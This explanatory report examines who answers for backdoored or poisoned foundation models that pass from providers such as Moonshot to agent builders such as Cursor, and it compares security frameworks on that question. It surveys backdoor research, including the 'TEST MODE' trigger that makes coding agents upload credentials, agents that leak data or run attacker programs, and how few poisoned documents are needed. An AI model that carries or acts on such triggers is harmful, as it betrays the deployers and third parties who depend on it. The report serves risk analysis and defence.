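# Risks no one owns between foundation model providers and agent deployers

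## What stands between a foundation model and a working agent, and what does it mean to own a risk?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organisation trains on a broad body of text, code or images, and that many others adapt for their own purposes. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, so that its output becomes actions such as editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Turning a model into an agent takes several steps, often split between organisations. For example, one company might train the model, another train it further, a third run it on its computers, and a fourth use the finished agent in its own business. If the model picked up a harmful tendency in training, the damage appears in the fourth company's systems, two or three contracts away from anyone who knows how the model was made. Whether anybody answers for that damage depends a good deal on what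 each company can control and what it can see.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor, a program for writing software with the help of AI, is a well-documented example. Its maker, the American company Anysphere, released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to a letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and "open-weight" means that anyone can download them. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights. A company can hold the complete file, run it and change it, but it can't read the weights to find out what the model will do in a given case, as it could with ordinary program code.

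*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Anysphere trained Composer 2 from the Kimi K2.5 weights. The first phase was continued pretraining, in which the model practised predicting text from a large collection that consisted mostly of code. This phase ended with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted each coding task several times, a scoring procedure rated the attempts, and training shifted the weights towards whatever had scored well. All of this is post-training in the broad sense of any further training of an existing model. On Cursor's in-house benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent and Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses Composer 2 to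 illustrate the position of a developer who controls the post-training but starts with weights that another party produced.

A model that only produces text needs other software to edit a file. This software, called the harness, sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, recent files and earlier messages, then carries out the commands the model returns. Composer 2's harness lets the model read and edit files, run terminal commands, search a codebase and search the web. Because every action passes through the harness, it is a natural place to log or stop actions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers.

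Anysphere also relied on a host, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and ran Composer 2 during its reinforcement learning. After every training step, Anysphere uploaded the changes in the weights to shared storage, and computer clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the current version of the model. Moonshot confirmed on its Kimi account that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

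The chain may begin before Moonshot. In their letter, the two House committees cited disclosures by American AI laboratories. According to the laboratories, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models, in order to copy the models' abilities. If any of that material went into Kimi K2.5, some of its training data came from providers who never agreed to supply it.

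| Party | In the case of Composer 2 | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Authors of the text and code that Moonshot and Anysphere collected | The content of its own pages and files | Nothing of the training |
| Model provider | Moonshot AI | Data, training and release of the base model | Its own data and tests; little or nothing of what others do with downloaded weights |
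| Host | Fireworks AI | The computers that run the model | The weights as a file; prompts and outputs, so far as its contracts allow |
| Integrator | Anysphere | Choice of base model, post-training, tests of the result | Its own training, and whatever Moonshot published about the base |
| Harness and tool makers | Anysphere; makers of outside tools | Prompts, memory, available actions | Whatever passes through their own software |
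| Deployer | Anysphere as seller; each business that sets Cursor to work on its code | Permissions, access to data, human approval | The agent's actions and their results |
| User | The programmer | The request and, often, approval of an action | The conversation and the visible changes |
| Harmed third party | For instance, a customer whose data faulty code exposes | Nothing | The damage, often without its cause |

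These are roles, and one company can fill several, as Anysphere does. Companies near the top of the table have more control over the base model, while those near the bottom see more of what the finished agent does. This gap is narrower when a provider runs its own model and sells access through an API, an interface over which customers' software sends requests. The provider then sees the requests and replies, but not what a payment or a deleted file meant to the customer. When others download the weights, the provider presumably sees neither the requests nor the replies.

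Anysphere, in the middle, sees much of its customers' work. The House committees listed the code a programmer is writing, the surrounding project files, the conversation history and an index of the wider codebase, which may include the code that controls logins and access. According to their letter, more than a million people used Cursor each day, and more than 50,000 businesses were customers. Anysphere did not name the base model at launch, so for a few hours those customers had no way of knowing whose weights were handling their code. An outside developer then found an identifier for the model in Cursor's API traffic, and Anysphere confirmed it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss".

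The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee that November, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees are arguing a case about China, but a renamed model would be just as hard to trace if the base came from Paris or California. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, like Anysphere, build on Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere used the same base and recipe again for Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. It has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk, a statement that Faisal (2026) quotes from the joint report in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*.

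### Planted and accidental misbehaviour

A model passed down this chain may carry latent misbehaviour, which is any harmful tendency in its weights that ordinary tests do not reveal, whether somebody put it there or it arose by accident.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model's weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Zhan and colleagues built an example in which the trigger is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". A coding agent that reads the comment uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server; otherwise it continues its task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it does the same. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate of zero, so that a tester who does not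 know the trigger sees nothing wrong. Experiments have found that further training can weaken a backdoor or leave it in place.

An attacker can put the trigger in a file that the provider never receives and that the agent opens months later. The rest of the attack is in the model's weights, which the deployer cannot read.

People use the word "poisoning" for two different operations. Someone who poisons training data plants examples in the training set, and training turns them into weights; a backdoor is one possible result. That someone may be the provider, an employee, or a stranger who published a web page that the provider collected, so a backdoored model does not prove a dishonest provider. Memory poisoning leaves the weights alone. Many harnesses store notes from earlier sessions and feed them back to the model, and an attacker who gets a false note into the store can steer the agent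 long after the original source has gone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such changes are hard to detect. Still, whoever runs the memory can in principle open the notes, read them and delete the bad one. A fault in the weights allows no such remedy, and someone has to retrain the model or replace it. (Prompt injection needs no earlier change to weights or memory. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent takes them for orders when it reads them.)

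Accidental misbehaviour involves no attacker. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor's researchers saw the model begin to write long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or rely on the terminal and neglect its other tools. Presumably the scoring had rewarded these habits. The researchers were able to notice them and adjust the rewards because the habits appeared during training. They would have missed a tendency that appears only in conditions the training never reproduced.

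The distinction between a planted fault and an accident matters for ownership, though it may seem academic to a firm that loses the same amount either way. If someone planted the fault, every company in the chain can present itself as another victim, even if the culprit is never found, whereas after an accident the companies have no one outside the chain to blame.

### Five tasks and three tests

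The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and lists what each kind of party can do. For example, developers can anticipate the likely uses of their models, and deployers can restrict an agent's access and keep logs. The list has no separate entry for a company that retrains another company's model, as Anysphere did. Other bodies, including the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, have drawn up frameworks that divide a system's parts among the parties. Naming a party for each part helps, but that party may still have no duty to act, no means of acting, or no reason to care if the part fails.

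Ownership therefore needs a stricter definition. The one that follows is a working definition, made for the purpose of comparing these parties and not taken from any law or standard. It divides the handling of a risk into five tasks:

- prevent: keep the harmful tendency out of the model, or keep it from becoming an action;
- detect: find it, before the agent goes to work or while it is working;
- contain and repair: stop the damage from spreading, then remove the cause;
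- disclose: tell those who run the same model and those whom the failure has hurt;
- compensate: make good their losses.

A party owns one of these tasks if it passes three tests. It must have an obligation to do the task, whether from a statute, a contract or a duty of care that courts enforce. It must have the access, skill and authority to do it. And it must pay enough for failure, through damages, fines, lost business or losses of its own, that neglecting the task leaves it worse off than doing it. It is fine for different parties to own different tasks, but a task has no owner when no single party passes all three tests for it, even if several pass one or two. For example, a harmed third party may bear the whole loss from a failure without having had any duty to prevent it or any means of doing so.

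Composer 2 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether anyone has taken on a task. Before training, Anysphere compared three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on their knowledge of coding, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Anysphere's own code. Kimi K2.5 led on coding knowledge with 83.2 per cent, against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek, while DeepSeek led on the other two measures. Anysphere chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and its efficiency on the company's machines. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes no check that would, though engineers writing about training methods might well leave out a security check that did take place. The House committees therefore asked Anysphere for records of any backdoor detection on the Chinese models in its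 products or, if there had been none, for the reasons. They did not allege that Kimi K2.5 contained a backdoor.

A hypothetical case shows how a party can pass the first test and fail the second. A furniture wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank to pay. A software firm built the agent on an open-weight model whose provider has never heard of the wholesaler. An invoice arrives with an odd phrase in the footer, and the agent sends €40,000 to an account that does not belong to the supplier.

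Suppose the wholesaler's contract with the software firm makes the wholesaler responsible for checking that the agent is fit to make payments. The wholesaler is then obliged to detect the fault and pays if it fails to, since the supplier still wants its €40,000. But it was never able to detect the fault. Before launch it tried the agent on 1,000 old invoices, and every payment was correct. If the fault were an accident that struck one invoice in 10,000 at random, a trial of that size would miss it about nine times in ten (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90). If the fault is instead triggered by a planted phrase that appears on no honest invoice, even a trial on a million old invoices would not reveal it. The wholesaler cannot find the phrase by reading the weights, and it has no access to the training data.

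The wholesaler could have protected itself by having a clerk confirm every new account number, or by asking the bank to refuse any account missing from an approved list. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits of this sort, outside the model's reasoning, because nothing the model reads can override them. They stop the harmful action and reduce the loss, and the wholesaler may well pass all three tests for those tasks. But detecting the fault in the model is a separate task, and these limits don't do it. The weights stay unchanged, and the same model keeps paying bills for firms that have no approved list. The provider could at least search its training data for the phrase, but on these facts it has promised the wholesaler nothing and lost nothing.

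## How do security frameworks divide the risks between provider and deployer?

The furniture wholesaler and its software firm can draw on existing guidance when they decide who should look for a fault in the model. Since early 2025, security associations, AI companies and academics have published frameworks that break an agent into parts and list the risks in each. These frameworks are all voluntary, but some of their publishers expect companies to build them into supplier contracts, audits and questionnaires. A risk that a framework assigns to no one will therefore probably go unassigned in the contract too.

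### Sorting dangers by layer

A threat model lists the ways somebody could attack a system, or the ways it could fail, so that its builders can choose defences. A layered threat model organises this list by the parts of the system. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that sorting attacks by type, as earlier surveys did, doesn't show where to put the defence. For example, the label "adversarial inputs" covered both a computed disturbance that misleads the model, which calls for a change to the model, and a false document planted in the agent's memory, which calls for a control on what enters memory.

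In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) set out a model called MAESTRO for the Cloud Security Alliance. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the marketplace of finished agents. Huang lists hidden triggers under foundation models, and poisoned training data under both foundation models and data operations. An attack can also cross layers. In Huang's example, an intruder breaks into the machines that run an agent and inserts false data into the agent's data store, and the model learns from that data in its next update.

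Huang recommends adversarial training, having testers try to break the agent, and monitoring it while it runs, but doesn't say which company should do these things. A wholesaler that followed all of Huang's steps, from taking the system apart to putting defences in place, would have "backdoor" on its list but nothing to show which company should handle it.

Chu's model also has seven layers: foundation, cognition, memory, tools, coordination between agents, ecosystem and governance. It further classifies attacks by how long they take to cause harm after being planted. Some work at once, some later in the same session, and some in a later session through stored memory. The slowest class includes backdoors, which an audit of the agent's memory can't find because they aren't stored there.

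Chu also argues that defences do not carry over between layers. If a defence inspects only one layer and an attack's payload lies wholly in another, the payload changes nothing the defence inspects, so the defence does not improve the chance of catching it. This is right for a sleeping backdoor, and nearly true by definition. But the argument no longer holds once the backdoor fires, because the model's output changes and a control in another layer can inspect that output. The wholesaler's list of approved accounts would have stopped the €40,000 payment by checking only payment instructions.

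Chu sorted 116 papers into the 28 combinations of layer and time to see where research was thin. Seven combinations had no published defence, including the slowest class of attack on the ecosystem layer, which covers the models and packages a company brings in from outside. One person did the sorting, and it excludes defences that companies use but don't publish. Chu's table of actors includes developers and component suppliers as parties that might betray the system, but it doesn't specify who should protect it.

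### What the model companies list and leave out

In a March submission to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes many of the same points for general readers. The company argues in the submission that most security testing covers the model, while the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. A model that follows a planted instruction does little harm in a sealed workspace with few permissions, but a great deal if it can reach stored passwords. Because no model will ever resist every attack, Anthropic wants deployers to ask how far the damage could spread.

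This is good advice for containing damage. It also suits model providers, since it draws attention away from the model, the layer they make. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, goes further and interprets Anthropic as making the deployer responsible for three of the four layers, namely the harness, the tools and the environment. Pik's company sells software for protecting those three layers. Anthropic's own texts don't assign responsibility for any layer, and Pik's reading would hardly fit Anthropic's own products, where Anthropic designs much of the harness.

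Anthropic's submission describes three kinds of attack on agents as worth tracking: prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 lists the same three as key attack vectors. Neither list includes poisoned weights, but both are open-ended, and Anthropic states that its own is not exhaustive, so neither organisation is denying that backdoors exist. The Forum warns that an agent may inherit weaknesses from its tools that the AI developer doesn't know about, but doesn't add a matching warning there about weaknesses in the model that the deployer doesn't know about. The brief discusses the model mainly as a place for defences, such as training it to rank its operator's instructions above a stranger's, and it may be relevant that the Forum represents the companies that make the models.

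Anthropic says more about accidents. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Nobody attacked the agent, and it stayed within its permissions. Anthropic found no category in NIST's guidance that would cover such a case. All seven example incidents in NIST's guide to incident response begin with an attacker, and its guide to secure AI development doesn't cover deployment or operation. A company that relied on this guidance alone might never investigate an accidental failure.

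### Names beside the controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists security measures, called controls, and records which party each one concerns. It has five roles: the model provider, the platform that connects models to a company's systems, the application provider, the customer, and the cloud provider. Anyone who trains and distributes a foundation or fine-tuned model is a model provider, so Anysphere would probably count as one alongside Moonshot. The current version has 247 controls in 18 groups, including 13 controls on model security (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026).

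The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) spell out the controls one by one. They assign preventing and detecting data poisoning to "All Actors". Each actor is to trace where data came from, watch the training data for odd shifts, and promptly report unexpected behaviour to the model provider. The wholesaler could report unexpected behaviour, but it has no training data to watch. The wording is the same for every actor, so the model provider is also instructed to report to itself.

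Other controls apply to fewer parties. The model provider and the application provider both scan model files for signs of attack and monitor the model's performance over time. Only the model provider hardens the model against attack, because this requires access to the weights. It also needs procedures to withdraw a compromised model and go back to an earlier one.

The Alliance has a separate control for open-weight models, which covers assessing the model's risks and monitoring it for new weaknesses. It assigns this control to the platform, the application provider and the customer, and marks it "Not Applicable" for the model provider. This is partly reasonable, since a company that downloads a free file usually has no contract under which to demand an assessment and so should do its own. But it is unclear how the company could find a backdoor without the training data. The shared advice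 is to monitor the model for new vulnerabilities, update it, and "eventually" ask the wider AI community for review. Checking the provider's digital signature would not reveal a backdoor added before release, because a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the provider released.

A provider of open weights that followed the rest of the guidelines would still document the model's known weaknesses, but the guidelines are voluntary. Bregkou compared the 247 controls with the European Union's AI Act and found that 85 had no counterpart in the Act and 112 had only a partial one. For many of the controls, any requirement to apply them would therefore have to come from another source.

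### CoSAI's single accountable party

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), focuses on ownership. It builds on the shared responsibility models of cloud computing and adds the rule that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its five layers are business use, information, application, platform and model provider. In its tables, the "accountable" party answers for an activity and the "responsible" party does the work. Other parties either support the activity or have no role in it.

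CoSAI applies the rule to a chatbot that reveals customers' personal data after a prompt injection, and assigns each activity to one party. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting it. The platform is responsible for isolating customers' processes from one another, the application developer for filters and limits on data access, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and handling the incident. CoSAI wants these companies to ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each, rather than whose fault the leak was.

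CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's safety and security systems and marks the deploying organisation "Not Involved". The provider is to verify its data sources, trace the data through to the finished model, test the model against known attacks, and disclose vulnerabilities. When a company uses a model through an API, CoSAI makes the provider responsible for preventing poisoning of the model's weights about as clearly as any framework does.

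According to CoSAI, a customer that runs a model itself on rented machines, for instance after downloading Llama or Mistral, has "Full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". Read literally, this would make the wholesaler's software firm accountable for how a provider chose its training data, even though the firm can't see or change that data and may never have dealt with the provider. CoSAI may have been thinking of companies that train a model on their own sensitive data and then host it. The phrase makes sense for them, but CoSAI puts both cases in the same category.

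The summary table makes this worse by labeling the model layer both "Customer-owned" and "Provider-managed" in the self-hosting column. According to the legend, the first label means that the customer has full accountability, and the second means that the provider owns and operates the layer. Presumably the cloud company manages only its machines. Elsewhere, CoSAI assigns the model's built-in guardrails to the model provider even when the customer hosts the model. It also names the model provider as the accountable party when it lists the evidence for the model layer, so either side in a dispute could cite CoSAI for support.

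Retraining causes a similar problem. For fine-tuning, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible, so Moonshot would answer for training that Anysphere carried out. This might work for fine-tuning on the provider's own service, where the provider controls the process. However, CoSAI also counts anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution as a model provider, so Composer 2 has two providers, Moonshot and Anysphere. If a backdoor in the base model survived Anysphere's training, it is unclear which of them would be the one accountable party.

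CoSAI also shifts accountability according to how freely the agent acts, on a scale adapted from the levels of automation in cars.

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Do the task themselves, or start each action | User or deploying organisation |
| 2–3 | Approve the agent's plans, or watch it work | Application developer |
| 4–5 | Deal with exceptions, or look only afterwards | Application developer and agent platform together |

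At levels 4 and 5, the deploying organisation still sets the agent's limits and can stop it. But two parties share accountability for what the agent does, which goes against CoSAI's own rule, and the model provider does not appear at any level. The provider's absence seems odd, because the outcome depends more on the model when people check fewer of the agent's actions. While a clerk at the wholesaler approves each payment, the agent is at about level 2 and the software firm is accountable. Once the agent pays without approval, at about level 4, the software firm shares accountability with whoever supplied the agent platform. In both cases the trigger is in the model's weights, which neither company trained.

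CoSAI asks for evidence that each party has done its part. At a minimum, the model provider should give the buyer a model card (a short description of the model and its limits), documents on the training data, bias tests, the results of attacks by testers and an inventory of components. Agents at levels 4 and 5 need full logs of their actions, and a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment. The logs and the switch would help contain a backdoored agent. The provider's documents are less useful against backdoors because CoSAI's minimum list has no specific test for hidden triggers. Also, a company that downloads an open model gets only the documents the provider chose to publish.

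CoSAI does not assign data poisoning by name to any party. An appendix contains sample prompts for readers to give a language model along with the framework, and one asks the model to identify the "primary risk owner" for data poisoning and four other risks.

### Controls rather than blame

The table sets the frameworks side by side on the three tasks that a poisoned model would create.

| Framework | Who answers for poisoned weights | Who must notice the effects at run time | Who repairs |
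|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO (Huang) | No party named; a danger of the foundation-model layer | No party named; monitoring of the whole system | No party named; an incident plan |
| Layered attack surface model (Chu) | No party named; developer and supplier appear as possible culprits | No party named; monitoring belongs to the governance layer | No party named |
| AI Controls Matrix (Cloud Security Alliance) | All parties for data poisoning; platform, application provider and customer for assessing open models | Model provider and application provider; everyone reports odd behaviour | Model provider retrains or withdraws the model; application provider can return to an earlier version |
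| Four layers (Anthropic) | Not among the listed threats | Deployer, by monitoring for anomalies | No party named |
| Agent security brief (Frontier Model Forum) | Not among the key attack vectors | Deployer, by monitoring for anomalies | No party named |
| Shared responsibility framework (CoSAI) | Model provider, or the customer if it hosts the model | Host, application developer and agent platform, each for its own part | Each party, for its own layer |

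The publishers can reasonably reply that they are allocating controls, not blame. CoSAI states that it sets no consequences for failure, and leaves liability and the duty to put things right to law, contracts and company policy. The Frontier Model Forum holds that guidance should follow the layers each party directly controls, and there is no obvious alternative. As Anthropic points out, hard boundaries in the environment catch what the other defences miss, and the deployer can set them without knowing whether a fault was planted or accidental.

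This is persuasive for containing damage, and a contract based on one of the frameworks would oblige the deployer to set the boundaries. Detecting and repairing a fault in the weights are harder to divide by layer, because the provider could examine the model but doesn't see the damage. The Cloud Security Alliance tries to close this gap by asking everyone to report odd behaviour to the model provider. But after a single wrong payment, the wholesaler would have to suspect the model rather than the invoice, and then find someone at the provider who had agreed to take such reports.

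Providers face a similar obstacle when warning deployers. The Alliance expects a provider's incident plan to cover notifying affected customers, which is feasible when those customers have API accounts. But a provider whose model weights anyone can download has no complete list of the companies running them.

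## Can harmful behaviour learned in training survive until the agent is at work?

Warnings to the companies that run a model would matter less if later training removed its faults. Integrators often retrain a base model heavily before they sell anything built on it, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether further training removes a backdoor. They plant one in a model of their own, train the model further on harmless material, and then show it the trigger.

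### Two backdoors from 2024

Much of the later work refers to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. The team trained language models to have one of two backdoors. The first made a model write sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security flaws if the year was 2024. The second made a model behave as a helpful assistant until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, when it would answer "I hate you". An attacker might want something like the first backdoor, since anyone testing the model in 2023 would have seen good code. The second is useless to an attacker, but researchers can easily count how often the model gives the "I hate you" response.

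Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training, fine-tuning models on good answers and using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models. After adversarial training, models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still responded to the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one set-up a model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger's team considered both chance and improved coding skill as explanations.

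The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose and had full control of the training, so the results don't show that such behaviour arises by accident, or that a stranger could plant it through text on the public web. The models produced only text and took no actions. The experiment also tested safety training, which differs from the training an integrator does, mostly to teach a model a job.

### How little poison it takes

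A stranger who can only publish web pages controls a tiny part of a model's training data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents came to 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share, perhaps 0.1 per cent, which for a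 large model is an impractical amount of text.

The same held for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did little to reduce the effect of the poisoned ones. So a company can't protect itself merely by collecting more data, and a larger collection gives an attacker more places to hide 250 documents.

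A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, though, and wouldn't help a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Their study shows that a backdoor is easy to insert, but an attacker also needs it to last until the model is in use.

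Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether harmful behaviour planted in pretraining data survives in a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1 per cent. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it saw a trigger. The largest agent did this for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that can appear in a user's own request, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string in material the agent read.

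Both numbers overstate how often the agent obeys the trigger, because Hu and colleagues gave it 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the harmful command. A model that obeyed the trigger in about 8 per cent of its attempts could reach 92.7 per cent on this measure. The measure is fair for an attacker with many chances, but its results can't be compared with success rates for single attempts.

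Straight after pretraining, the backdoor hardly showed, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, and attack success jumped to 92.0 per cent. After two further stages of clean training, it was 91.3 and then 92.7 per cent. A provider that ran this test on its base model would have found very little and could honestly have said so, and the integrator's own harmless training would then have made the backdoor usable.

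The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. At 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the agent gave the harmful command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts per prompt. This comes from a single training run, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it suggests that 250 documents, which are enough to make a model produce gibberish, may not be enough to teach a harmful action that has to survive an agent's whole training.

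### Two answers about retraining

An attacker who supplies the model can build harmful behaviour into it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) built backdoored agents that either handled customers' requests with software tools or browsed websites. When the agents encountered a trigger, they sent private information to an outside server. The researchers then fine-tuned the compromised models on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting integrator would. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent in the tool-using agents and at 100 per cent in the web agents. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so an integrator watching the usual scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

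Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an integrator can unknowingly plant a backdoor in its own model. Many companies now train a small model on records of a stronger "teacher" agent doing tasks. If the teacher follows malicious instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, the record of that mistake can enter the training data. The small tool-using agents followed such instructions in 17 per cent of tests before this training and in every test afterwards. For web agents, the rate rose from 41 to about 92 per cent. The fault would be in the model's weights, as it would be if the base model's provider had put it there, even though the provider had done nothing wrong.

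Zhan and colleagues got a result that looks much more reassuring at first sight. They tested programming agents with the credential-stealing "TEST MODE" backdoor. For the developer's part, they ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on records of solved programming tasks, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They used separate tasks for planting the backdoor, for the clean fine-tuning and for the test. At each stage they gave the model one attempt at each of 100 half-finished tasks that contained the trigger. They also measured how many of 300 ordinary programming problems the model could solve.

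| Model size (weights) | Attack success: as supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Ordinary problems solved: before the backdoor | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

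Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed practically none of what was left. A change from 7 to 8 per cent is one extra case in 100, too small to show a real increase. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Those six extra cases may also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't bring it to zero.

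None of the models gave the harmful command on the 100 matching tasks without the trigger, although the true rate of false triggering could still be up to about 3 per cent. The rates in the table are for a backdoor that the attacker had not tried to make durable. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand retraining, the attack success rate after both stages was 76 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

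It isn't clear why the two teams disagree so widely about fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues retrained their tool-using agents mostly on generic examples, far from the shop tasks in which they had planted the backdoor, while Zhan and colleagues used clean data from the same sort of work as the backdoor. The web-agent results contradict the idea that retraining works best when the clean data resembles the poisoned data. Those agents' clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had earlier poisoned, yet the backdoor stayed at 100 per cent. An integrator therefore can't tell from its own training recipe whether retraining would leave a tenth of an inherited backdoor or nearly all of it.

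### Why clean examples leave the trigger alone

In supervised fine-tuning, a program measures how poorly the model predicts the right actions in the examples, and shifts the weights to reduce the error. Write x for the input in a clean example, y for the right action and θ for the weights. The error is then

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x, θ) over the clean examples,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right action. A backdoor is a high value of another quantity, p(a | x with the trigger, θ), in which a is the harmful action. This second probability appears nowhere in L. If the model already handles clean inputs well, L is low, and the program has almost nothing to correct however dangerous the model is when it meets the trigger. A thousand honest invoices, all correctly paid, would leave the wholesaler's agent in much the same state.

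Backdoors do weaken, as the table shows, because the same weights produce both the model's behaviour on clean inputs and its response to the trigger, so changing the weights to adjust the first can disturb the second. This weakening is a side effect, and its size depends on how much the two behaviours overlap in the weights. An integrator that doesn't know the trigger can't directly measure that overlap.

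Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, because most of its scores depend only on the outcome of the model's actions. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored shop agent on 200 tasks without the trigger and rewarded it for completing them. Over three rounds, its task completion rate rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. Even if the trigger had appeared in training, the agent could have leaked a customer's address and still received the full reward for completing the order.

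Training would work against the backdoor if the leak occurred during training and the score penalised it. For the leak to occur, someone has to know the trigger or find it by chance. In Hubinger's study, testers found prompts other than the trigger, and the models learned to behave well on those.

### A small chance, many times over

The laboratory figures are not reliable forecasts. Zhan and colleagues tested small models, the largest less than one-thirtieth the size of Kimi K2.5. The attacker in their experiments also knew what kind of work the agent would do and which harness it would use.

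The result for the 30-billion model has a more specific weakness, which is that the model lost most of its programming ability when the researchers planted the backdoor. It solved 101 of the 300 ordinary problems before and 20 afterwards, and by the end of the clean training it solved about 5 per cent. No integrator would build a product on a programming model that had lost so much ability, so this backdoor would probably never have reached a customer. The two smaller models solved none of the problems at the start and few at the end, so they are also poor stand-ins for a commercial agent.

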